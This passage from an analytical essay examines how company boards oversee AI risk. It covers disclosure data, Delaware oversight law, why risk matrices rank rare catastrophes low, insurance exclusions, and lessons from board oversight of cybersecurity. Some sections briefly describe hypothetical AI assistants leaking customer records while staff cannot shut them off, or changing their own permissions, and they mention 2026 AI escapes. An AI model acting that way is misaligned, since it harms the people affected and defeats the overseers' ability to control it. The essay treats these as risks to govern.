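Committees have spread quickly, with EY's figure rising from 11 to 40 per cent in a year. There is less evidence of information reaching those committees. Only 16 per cent of the 80 companies described how managers report to the board on AI, and 9 per cent gave any indication of how often. For cybersecurity the figures were 100 and 99 per cent. The difference is partly due to law. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began requiring companies to describe how they govern cyber risk, and it has no equivalent rule for AI. Before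 that rule, companies disclosed far less about cybersecurity too. Some managers surely report to their boards on AI without their companies disclosing it, but outsiders can't tell those companies from ones whose committees get no regular reports.

### How many directors understand AI

Estimates of AI expertise on boards differ even more. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) puts the share of S&P 500 directors with such expertise at 2.7 per cent in 2025, up from 1.5 per cent in 2021. Morgan Stanley, using data ISS compiled in June 2026, counted almost 700 outside directors with AI skills, around a fifth of the total. If boards had eleven members, the first figure would mean that about three companies in ten have such a director, and the second that a typical company has two.

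A few months of recruitment can't explain the difference between the Conference Board's figure and ISS's. The Conference Board looked at expertise that companies disclosed, while ISS applies its own classification, which appears to be generous. Nearly two-thirds of the directors whom ISS credits with AI skills joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, before most companies had used a modern language model. Morgan Stanley infers that these directors are unlikely to have held an executive job while a company was adopting AI. EY also found that the AI experience in directors' biographies ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Most of the companies that added AI to a biography did so for someone already on the board.

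The Conference Board's 2.7 per cent may be a share of directors or a share of companies, because its press release describes the comparable figure for technology skills, 51 per cent, both ways. If it is a share of companies, it disagrees even more with Morgan Stanley's finding that 68 per cent of companies had at least one director with AI skills.

Executives' opinion falls between the two. In the Conference Board survey, 23 per cent called their board highly fluent in AI, 51 per cent called it moderately fluent, and 25 per cent said it had little or no fluency. These ratings may be generous because executives answer to their boards.

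### Which dangers companies name

Companies say much more about AI in the risk factors of their annual reports than they do about governing it. The Conference Board found that 12 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2023 and 83 per cent in 2025. Its definition of AI is broad and includes robotics and automation, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025). A mention can also be brief. EY found AI in the risk factors of 89 per cent of the 80 companies it examined, but only 36 per cent gave it a risk factor of its own.

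The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) covers filings up to mid-August 2025. Reputational harm was the AI risk that S&P 500 companies mentioned most often, at 38 per cent, typically from a failed AI project or a chatbot that embarrasses the brand. Cybersecurity followed at 20 per cent. Forty companies warned that AI makes attacks larger or more sophisticated, and 41 mentioned changing regulation. When the Conference Board surveyed executives, cybersecurity came first. Some 58 per cent named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company, compared with 33 per cent for privacy. The lawyers who write filings for shareholders evidently have different worries from the managers who answered the survey.

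Only one of these counts covered anything close to catastrophe. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies for AI-related words. The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. That is about half the Conference Board's latest figure, mainly because the sample includes thousands of smaller companies and stops a year earlier.

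The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and sorted them using a published taxonomy of AI dangers. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, including new compliance costs and falling behind rivals. Many companies also mentioned cyberattacks and fraud. The researchers found no sentences about dangerous AI capabilities or the risks of many AI systems interacting. Their sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which train frontier models. Anthropic's prospectus, which warns of existential risk, came later.

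If catastrophic AI risk were a common concern, it would probably have appeared in the filings of at least one of the 50 companies, but the search could have missed rarer mentions. Twenty of the companies were drawn at random across industries, and if one company in ten mentioned such risks, a draw of twenty would miss them all about 12 per cent of the time. The search also selected individual sentences containing AI terms, so it could have missed a warning about pathogens in the next sentence. The taxonomy puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in a single category, so the many sentences about hackers could hide a few about more serious dangers. The filings also predate Mythos and the escapes of 2026.

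Most of the silence is unsurprising, since risk factors exist to inform shareholders. A pandemic started with a chatbot's help is no more a special risk for a hotel chain than any other pandemic, so we can infer little from its absence about whether managers have considered it. The warnings companies do include can be just as uninformative. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26 per cent of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while only 7 per cent did the reverse. Some of the 26 per cent face real competition or attacks from AI users. Others have probably copied a law firm's standard paragraph, and boilerplate was common in every group the researchers read. Large technology companies also tended to attribute social harms to other people's misuse of AI rather than to their own systems.

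### Does more talk of AI go with better governance?

A study of 53 large US companies offers a tempting answer. Bonelli (2026), in *When AI Disclosure Intensifies*, counted AI-related terms in each company's annual reports from 2020 to 2024. He also counted phrases that suggest trouble with governance, such as "material weakness", restated accounts or an official investigation. If *A* is the number of AI terms and *G* the number of trouble phrases, his basic estimate is:

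ln(1 + *G*) = 0.0148*A* − 0.00006*A*² + effects for each company and year

The curve rises to a peak at *A* = 0.0148 ÷ (2 × 0.00006), or about 123 terms, and then falls. A company that went from 10 terms to 50 would be expected to have a little over 50 per cent more trouble phrases, while one that went from 123 to 200 would be expected to have roughly 30 per cent fewer. Bonelli suggests that companies first adopt AI faster than their controls can adapt, and that the controls later catch up.

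The falling part of the curve is based on about 20 of the 265 reports, those with more than 123 AI terms. He selected the companies, which were mostly technology firms and included no banks or insurers. The highest counts, up to 234 terms in the main measure, probably include a good deal of general language about digital technology, because no company had more than 33 when he counted only explicit AI words in the 2024 reports. Searching for a trouble phrase such as "material weakness" also can't distinguish a company that has one from a company that warns it might find one. Longer reports will also tend to contain more AI terms and more trouble phrases.

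Bonelli acknowledges that his data measure disclosure, not the quality of governance. He tested whether stronger oversight changes the pattern and found no clear effect, partly because nearly all his companies used one of the four biggest auditors and few had a chief executive who also chaired the board. He did not measure whether a company had an AI committee. The study gives a board reason to examine its controls more closely when mentions of AI in its annual report rise sharply, but it doesn't support the idea that talking more about AI will improve those controls.

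### Delaware's duty of oversight

American directors have a legal reason to prefer committees. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. This duty comes from a 1996 case involving Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a system exists to bring them important information. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach the duty in two ways, by utterly failing to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it provides.

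Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith and not just poor judgement. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The shareholders pointed out that the board had no food safety committee, did not discuss food safety regularly and had no procedure for managers to report problems. Managers had been dealing with food inspectors all along, but this did not defeat the claim, because nothing required them to tell the board. In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

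A lawyer who reads those decisions will advise a board to put its most dangerous activity into a charter, schedule it on the agenda and record the discussion in the minutes. This is easy to do for AI. But courts penalize directors far more readily for having no oversight system than for having a bad one. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into thousands of customers' systems. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but according to the complaint, the full board had heard nothing from them about it for more than two years. The judge disapproved but did not find bad faith. Like the employers in Edelman's research, directors can protect themselves with a structure that does little.

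Directors' duty of oversight has more force where a statute already applies. The judge in the SolarWinds case doubted that directors could be liable for failing to oversee an ordinary business risk, as opposed to a violation of law. Blue Bell was subject to food safety rules and Boeing to aviation rules. A large AI developer now has to comply with SB 53, so its directors would be in a weaker position if they ignored reports that the company was breaking its own safety framework. No such statute on catastrophic risk covers an insurer that rents the model. Its directors are more exposed if the assistant breaks insurance or privacy law, so a sensible legal adviser will tell them to focus on those laws.

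A committee also increases directors' legal risk, which may make it more useful than the low legal standard suggests. Shareholders can demand to see board minutes before they sue. Once managers have warned a committee in writing that a system is dangerous, its members can no longer say they didn't know, and ignoring the warning is the second way to breach the duty. A director who cares only about liability then has a reason to act on the warning, but also a reason to prefer vague reports.

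### What investors and proxy advisers ask for

Large investors vote at thousands of annual meetings and can't interview every board, so they rely on published documents and on firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis. Wenger reports that in Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65 per cent of US investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49 per cent wanted that responsibility written into a charter or similar document. Investors also want to know who briefs the board and how often, according to EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*.

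A company can satisfy most of these requests by describing what it already does. Disclosure is therefore a weak test of oversight, but it has some value, since a company must have appointed a manager to brief the board before it can name one. ISS and Glass Lewis sell governance research to investors, so they benefit when companies publish comparable facts. Of Wenger's examples, Lockheed Martin disclosed the most and faced no shareholder proposals on AI in 2025, while Meta disclosed less and faced several. She suggests that good disclosure may have prevented complaints, but Meta's products also attract far more critics.

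Shareholders can press harder by filing a proposal, a request that goes to a vote at the annual meeting. Among companies in the Russell 3000, proposals on AI rose from 18 in 2025 to 24 in 2026, while the total number of proposals fell by a fifth (The Conference Board, 2026). AI proposals seldom pass, but some have led companies to promise stronger oversight and reporting, according to Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues in *Recent Developments for Directors*. Proposals on energy, data handling and water use, which investors can compare from year to year, won the most support in 2026, ahead of those asking for broad AI governance frameworks.

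## How a catastrophic risk shrinks in a risk register

Managers usually send the board only the ten or so highest-scoring risks in the register, so a risk's rank largely determines whether directors discuss it. A very large but unlikely harm tends to rank low even when everyone who scores it is honest and competent.

### A data leak outranks a catastrophe

Suppose the insurer with the AI assistant adds two rows to its register. One is a leak of customer data through an ordinary staff mistake, such as an email to the wrong address. The other is an AI catastrophe that happens through the insurer's own use of the model.

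| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff leak customer data by mistake | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| AI catastrophe through the insurer's assistant | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Both sets of grades are reasonable. But the catastrophe already has the top impact grade, so its score wouldn't rise even if the insurer learned that it would be larger. A risk with a likelihood of 1 can't score more than 5, and 15 of the 25 squares on the grid score higher. The developer withdrawing its model at short notice, which the insurer scored at 6, therefore ranks above a disaster that might kill thousands of people.

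Each grade covers an enormous range. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example in which likelihood 1 means a chance below 1 per cent and impact 5 starts at one death or $10 million of damage. Losses of $10 million and $1 trillion both get a 5, although the second is 100,000 times the first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, "catastrophic" started at $100 billion. The researchers had tried $10 billion in a pilot and raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

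Many companies define the top grade as a loss that threatens their own survival. That makes sense for an insurer working out how much capital to hold, since damage beyond its own ruin doesn't change the answer. But under this definition, a fraud that bankrupts the company gets the same grade as a pandemic that kills a million people.

A more pessimistic estimate of likelihood wouldn't necessarily help. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If the insurer used the lower figure and graded the likelihood 2, the catastrophe would score 10, still below the leak.

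### What risk matrices get wrong

Risk managers call this grid a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that wide grades can give very different risks the same rating, which he called range compression. Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

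Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard counts both events as frequent but only the ounce as negligible, so it rates the first leak medium and the second high. Yet over a week the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

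Cox's harshest finding was that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more frequent risks are the less severe ones. Consider a matrix that scores likelihood and loss from 0 to 1 and grades anything above one half as high. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low, although its expected loss (likelihood times loss) is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a loss of 0.05 has one high grade, so the matrix rates it medium, although its expected loss is 0.035, a quarter as much. If likelihood and loss added up to 0.75 for every risk on a list, every risk rated low would have a larger expected loss than every risk rated medium. Company registers partly follow this pattern, because most common accidents are small and most disasters are rare.

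Krisper objects to multiplying grades because they are ranks, like places in a race. Finishing fourth doesn't mean taking twice as long as the runner who finished second. A score of 12 therefore doesn't mean 2.4 times as much risk as a score of 5.

One repair is to make each grade ten times the one before it, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) does for likelihood, alongside a severity scale that runs up to "Globally Catastrophic". If both scales have steps of ten, adding the grades is the same as multiplying the real quantities. Take a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and damage of $1 trillion, and a leak with an even chance and a cost of $2 million:

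- catastrophe: 10^-3 × 10^12 = 10^9, or $1 billion a year;
- leak: 0.5 × 2 × 10^6 = 10^6, or $1 million a year.

The catastrophe now ranks three steps above the leak instead of seven points below it.

Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution. Matrices give managers from different departments a common way to argue about risks, and a competent risk officer can still bring a low-scoring item to the board. Krisper would abandon them, though his research group is developing a quantitative tool. He prefers that analysts estimate a range for each likelihood and loss, simulate many possible outcomes and plot the chance that losses will exceed any given amount.

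An insurer could simulate data leaks because it has years of records on them. For catastrophic AI risk, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, reports that most analysis is still qualitative and that both the scenarios and the numbers are in dispute. A simulation would therefore mostly reproduce its builder's assumptions.

### Whose loss the company counts

Better numbers would not solve the whole problem, because a company and society add up different losses. Let *p* be the yearly probability of the catastrophe, *H* the harm to everyone, and *E* the company's equity, meaning the value of its shares. Then:

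- society's expected loss = *p* × *H*
- the company's expected loss = *p* × (the smaller of *H* and *E*)

A company's estimate of its own loss from a catastrophe has a ceiling because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists this problem first among the distortions that lead companies to take too little care.

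If *p* is 0.1 per cent a year, *H* is $1 trillion and *E* is $10 billion, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year and the company's is $10 million, or 1 per cent of society's.

These figures assume that any catastrophe would happen through this one company. If the insurer is instead one of 1,000 companies through which it is equally likely to happen, the insurer's share of society's expected loss is $1 million a year, and its owners' expected loss is $10,000 a year.

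| Risk and whose loss | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, everyone's loss | $1 billion |
| Catastrophe, the insurer's loss if it were the only possible cause | $10 million |
| Data leak, the insurer's loss | $1 million |
| Catastrophe, the insurer's loss as one of 1,000 possible causes | $10,000 |

Calculated properly, the catastrophe is therefore one hundredth as large a risk to the insurer as the leak. The matrix ranked the two correctly for the insurer, but only by luck. If a company were the only possible cause of the catastrophe, the catastrophe would be the bigger risk even to its shareholders, and the matrix would still rank it lower.

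The case for leaving catastrophe to developers is that the insurer can't do anything useful, so a low rank does no harm. But suppose that for $50,000 a year the insurer could restrict what its assistant can reach, halving the chance that a catastrophe happens through it. Society would gain $500,000 a year and the insurer's owners $5,000, so a manager who counts only the company's money would refuse. If the same restriction also prevented one data leak in ten, it would save the insurer $100,000 and the manager would approve it. The ranking therefore matters most for precautions that protect only outsiders, and least where one control prevents both dangers, as much of cybersecurity does.

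The ceiling on owners' losses is much higher for the largest developers. The owners of a developer worth $2 trillion would bear the full cost of a $1 trillion disaster. But a pandemic could cost more than the company was worth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than $10 trillion for direct health losses from Covid-19 in the United States alone. Victims also couldn't collect the share value, because it would collapse just when they needed it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

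### Materiality

Securities law has much the same effect on what companies tell investors. In the United States, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a Supreme Court decision, held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and its magnitude in light of the company's activity as a whole. This test is close to *p* times the smaller of *H* and *E*. An expected loss of $10,000 is immaterial to a company worth $10 billion, so the insurer's lawyers would be right to leave it out of the annual report.

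Anthropic's prospectus describes catastrophes mainly by their effect on the company. The version made public on October 26, 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One risk is that models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, leading to safety incidents, regulation and damage to Anthropic's reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". Another is that a serious accident at a rival developer could provoke a public backlash against the whole industry.

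Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". This seems partly fair, because the law required Anthropic to describe dangers to investors, but the company could also have said more about dangers to everyone else. However, the founders' letter in the same document does discuss avoiding AI's dangers.

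European sustainability rules use a wider test called double materiality. Large companies must report both what could hurt them financially and how they affect people and the environment. This puts some of *H* into the report, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on what it finds.

### Other ways to rank a rare disaster

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests changing the matrix, either by giving consequences more weight than likelihood or by replacing likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how badly prepared the company is. The size of the weight is arbitrary, so a manager can get either order by choosing the exponent. Squaring the insurer's impact grades still leaves the leak ahead, by 36 to 25, but cubing them puts the catastrophe ahead, by 125 to 108. Using vulnerability avoids the guess about probability, but a company is unprepared for almost any disaster somebody can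 imagine, so the list may grow too long to use.

Before scoring a risk, managers using scenario analysis take one event, such as the assistant sending out customers' records while staff can't shut it off, and work through what would happen hour by hour. This often uncovers practical gaps, such as a password that only one employee knows. But managers tend to choose events like those they have already seen.

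In a stress test, someone other than the company being tested chooses the scenario. The Federal Reserve, for example, gives the largest US banks a hypothetical severe recession and checks whether they would have enough capital left. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Supervisors could then compare the estimates before any disaster happened. But the estimates would cover only what insurers would have to pay out, which could be a small part of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster.

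In a reverse stress test, managers assume that the company has failed and work out what could have caused it. British supervisors have required many banks and insurers to do this since 2010. Nobody can dismiss a cause at the outset by giving it a likelihood score of 1. But the test can miss a disaster that the company contributes to and survives, because it starts from the company's own failure. The insurer could instead start from mass harm to outsiders and ask how its assistant might have been involved. That would take perhaps an afternoon, but I know of no supervisor that asks for it.

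Fixed limits avoid weighing risks against benefits. The insurer could decide never to let its assistant change its own permissions, however much money that would save. Developers attempt the same thing with capability thresholds. A limit covers only dangers that somebody foresaw, and an absolute one may block a valuable use to avoid a negligible risk. Companies can also move a limit when it becomes a burden, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

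### Can liability law bring the harm back?

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, its calculations would again include *H*, but only up to the value of its equity. Splitting the damages among companies could make them account for more of the harm. If a court divided $1 trillion equally among the 1,000 companies in the example, each would owe $1 billion and could pay it. Each would then face an expected loss of $1 million a year, equal to its share of society's loss, instead of $10,000.

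Courts seldom split damages among companies that may have caused an injury, because a victim normally has to show which defendant caused it. In 1980 the California Supreme Court made an exception for makers of the drug DES, who had sold an identical product, and divided the damages by market share. Companies that use the same AI model for different tasks are much less alike than the DES makers were.

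The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for disasters in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that signal a larger danger. If a kind of carelessness causes 1,000 minor accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, a court would add $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such accidents may be hard to identify. It also points out that governments, which often pay for disasters that insurers can't, would be judgment-proof too if the harm were existential.

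### What insurance could do

Compulsory insurance could make companies pay in advance for harm beyond their own assets. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends it for frontier developers, on the model of nuclear power. In the United States, commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. Private cover of that size would make little difference for AI. At *p* = 0.1 per cent, the expected cost to the two private layers would be $13.5 million a year, compared with $1 billion for society.

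The larger benefit would have to come from insurers' power to inspect, set conditions and refuse cover. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its standards later entered building codes. But insurance also lets a company worry less about accidents, because someone else pays. Trout (2025) concludes that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh that effect, and cites cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes, but only if the law requires developers to insure and a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together, provides the cover.

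Trout and Rajiv Dattani both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops a certification standard for AI agents. Dattani argues for a jointly owned insurer in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). Their employer could gain from such an insurance market, though Trout says it did not fund his article.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

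Insurers have mostly moved the other way. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses simply because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement that lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

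| Clause | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such filings, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues. A filing only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July said that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

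Insurers have good reason to worry about AI because many customers depend on the same few models. Three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the enterprise market for model access. This dependence strains the classic conditions for insurability that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies, including that losses happen by chance, can be estimated and are limited in size. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that a faulty AI inspection system could pass an entire production run of defective goods and produce thousands of identical claims. If the hypothetical insurer covered 1,000 small firms that used the same model, a single fault costing each firm $100,000 would produce $100 million of claims at once.

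This gives the insurer, as a seller of policies, a commercial reason to move AI up its own risk register. But its cheapest response is to exclude AI-related losses from its policies, which lowers the score without making any accident less likely.

Cover for AI is also growing. Specialist policies now pay up to $50 million for failures such as false answers and data leaks, and some British insurers are writing AI into their policies explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. But $50 million would cover only one twenty-thousandth of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Insurers also use "catastrophic" for smaller losses than AI researchers usually do. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that insurers apply the word to losses from around hundreds of millions of dollars, and use "societal-scale" for what AI researchers usually mean by it. Anthropic told investors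 that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports.

Critics of the exclusions mostly worry about commerce. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) makes the argument stated in its title. The effect on safety is mixed. A company that loses its cover has more reason to prevent small harms, because it will pay for them itself, but it also loses an insurer that might have inspected its systems. Its owners were never going to pay the part of a disaster's cost that exceeds the company's equity, and exclusions don't change that.

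### What supervisors can add

A supervisor can require a precaution even if it is unprofitable for the company. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the largest banks to hold extra capital because their failure would hurt everyone else. Shareholders then had more to lose, and the banks bore a financial cost for the harm they could do to others. No regulator has done the same for a company's contribution to an AI catastrophe.

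Supervisors more often work through the register, by creating a smaller but more likely risk for the company to list. California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. A developer might score such a violation 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Multiplied, these give 9, which would rank the violation above the catastrophe the framework is meant to prevent. Directors would then discuss the framework, but mainly to comply with it, so the benefit depends largely on whether the rule requires the right precaution.

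No such fine applies to the insurer. If its supervisor began testing whether firms could shut down their AI assistants within an hour, next year's register would likely include the embarrassing entry "fails the shutdown test", and the head of IT would probably get the money to fix the problem.

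## Does board oversight of cybersecurity reduce breaches?

An entry such as "fails the shutdown test" is useful only if the directors who read it can tell whether the repair worked. There is little evidence on whether they can do so for AI, which most boards took up only in the past few years. Cybersecurity is the closest precedent. It is a technical risk that few directors trained for, and regulators and advisers have pressed boards to oversee it for two decades. They spread the same methods that companies now use for AI, such as a committee with the subject in its charter, a regular report from the executive in charge and a list of questions to ask. The current cyber handbook from the US directors' association (NACD, 2026) includes more than a dozen tools, among them example reports and a discussion guide for decisions about AI.

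Cybersecurity is an easy test of board oversight. Unlike AI catastrophes, cybersecurity failures happen often enough to measure, and directors have had time to learn from them and can see results. Shareholders also want directors to succeed because they bear much of the damage. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, describes a study in which US companies that had a significant cyber incident often trailed the stock market for more than a year. If oversight does little for cybersecurity, it will probably do even less for a danger that mostly harms people outside the company. Success in cybersecurity, however, might not carry over to AI.

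### What US companies must disclose

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on cybersecurity disclosure. A listed company must describe in its annual report how its board oversees cyber threats, name any committee responsible and explain how that committee learns of the risks. It must also describe the relevant expertise of the managers in charge. When a company decides that an incident is material, it must disclose the incident within four business days under a new heading, Item 1.05.

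The SEC had also proposed that companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. But comment letters against the proposal outnumbered those in favour by nearly two to one, according to Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026), and the SEC dropped it. Companies therefore have to describe the cybersecurity knowledge of the executive who briefs the board, but not that of the directors.

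Many large companies voluntarily disclose their directors' cybersecurity experience. EY (2024) found that 71 per cent of Fortune 100 companies mentioned cybersecurity in at least one director's biography, up from 34 per cent in 2018. Such a mention may not reflect much expertise, though. Harvard Business Review (2026) cites a study of 239 directors who sat on cybersecurity committees at 62 firms, of whom only one had any formal education in the subject. Most smaller companies don't mention cybersecurity in their directors' biographies at all. Lowry and colleagues read the proxy statements of 1,000 companies drawn at random from the Russell 3000 and found that 14.7 per cent disclosed a director with cybersecurity skills or experience, while all of them disclosed a financial expert.

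The rule gave researchers a new count of incidents, but the count depends heavily on which heading companies use. In May 2024 an SEC official advised companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material and to report others under a general heading, Item 8.01. Debevoise (2025), a law firm, counted 17 companies that used Item 1.05 before that statement and nine that used it between then and the end of the year. The number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28 over the same periods. The total therefore rose from 23 to 37, though the second period was about two months longer, while a count of Item 1.05 alone would suggest that incidents had roughly halved. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026), which sorts filings by their content, identifies 309 about cyber incidents, of which 48 used Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, about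 two-thirds appeared under other headings.

### What directors without expertise do

For their field study, *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry and colleagues held 41 interviews with 38 people. Twenty were directors, five of whom had been directly responsible for cybersecurity at some point in their careers. The other 18 were security executives and consultants who brief boards. In three cases the researchers also spoke to a security executive who reported to one of the directors, so they could compare both accounts of the relationship.

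Directors with and without cybersecurity expertise did much the same things. Their boards received a report from the chief information security officer (CISO) at least once a year, heard from outside consultants, took training and asked questions. The non-experts took this work seriously. Half of all directors, and non-experts especially, worried that one of their companies would suffer the next famous breach.

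But most of the experts found the non-experts' questions superficial ("How are we doing?") or prompted by the news ("Could that happen to us?"). Some non-experts relied on lists of questions from professional associations. A consultant said these lists aren't enough because anyone can download the first question, but the useful ones are "the second, and third, and fourth, and fifth", which depend on the CISO's previous answers. An expert director described the usual briefing as a "dialogue of the deaf", after which everyone nods and thanks the speaker.

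Non-expert directors also relied on the CISO for coaching. CISOs taught them basic security, showed them what a good programme looks like, advised on how strong the company's defences ought to be and shaped what went into the board's reports. One CISO gave the board questions to ask. A finance chief would find this harder, because most audit committees include people who can read accounts. With AI, APRA's findings on Australian boards suggest that the vendor may even do the coaching.

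A board that relies on its CISO to explain cybersecurity is badly placed to notice when the CISO's reports are too flattering. Twelve of 16 executives and consultants were concerned that some CISOs filter what they tell boards to make themselves or their superiors look better. Fewer than half of the non-expert directors shared the concern. In a survey of 33 other CISOs for the same study, the median estimate was that 40 per cent of their peers do this. Only 2 per cent of those invited replied, so that figure is weak, but all except one of the 33 put the share above zero.

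The groups disagreed just as sharply about whether expertise matters:

| Question | Non-expert directors who said yes | Expert directors who said yes | Executives and consultants who said yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions? | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Does effective oversight need expertise? | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

One non-expert director invited the company's CISO to join the interview. When asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight, the director answered, "I don't see how it would." The CISO thought an expert would make oversight deeper and more structured.

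Such confidence is common. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 73 per cent of about 160 directors agreed that they understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it effectively, and 27 per cent thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert. But in an earlier survey, which Lowry and colleagues cite, 577 US directors rated their boards' performance on cybersecurity the lowest of 19 areas.

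Lowry and colleagues conclude that the non-experts' oversight is mostly symbolic, though nobody intends it to be. This is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described, since the boards carry out the recommended practices but gain no independent check from them. It also limits what the law can achieve. Directors who fear a lawsuit will try harder, but if they already believe they are doing the job properly, they will mostly do more of the same.

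An expert director can change what a company does. One director, who was also a chief information officer elsewhere, asked for an independent review of the company's security. When the rest of the board asked what the worry was, the director replied that nobody could know without looking. The company's chief information security officer admitted that the review would not have happened otherwise, and that it forced the team to measure how mature its defences were and plan improvements. A non-expert director at another company tried something similar by meeting the technology executives every two months for a "deep dive". The chief information officer there described the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director.

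This evidence comes from interviews, and Lowry and colleagues did not compare breaches at companies with and without expert directors. Only five of the directors were experts, and the researchers found participants through other participants, so like-minded people may be over-represented. Experts also have an interest in saying that boards need experts, as the researchers acknowledge. The non-experts' objections to appointing an expert are reasonable. A specialist's knowledge goes out of date, the other directors may stop thinking about the subject, and a small board may not want to give a seat to someone who can contribute little on other subjects. One CISO added that an expert director can become too involved and take up the security team's time.

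### Why breach counts mislead

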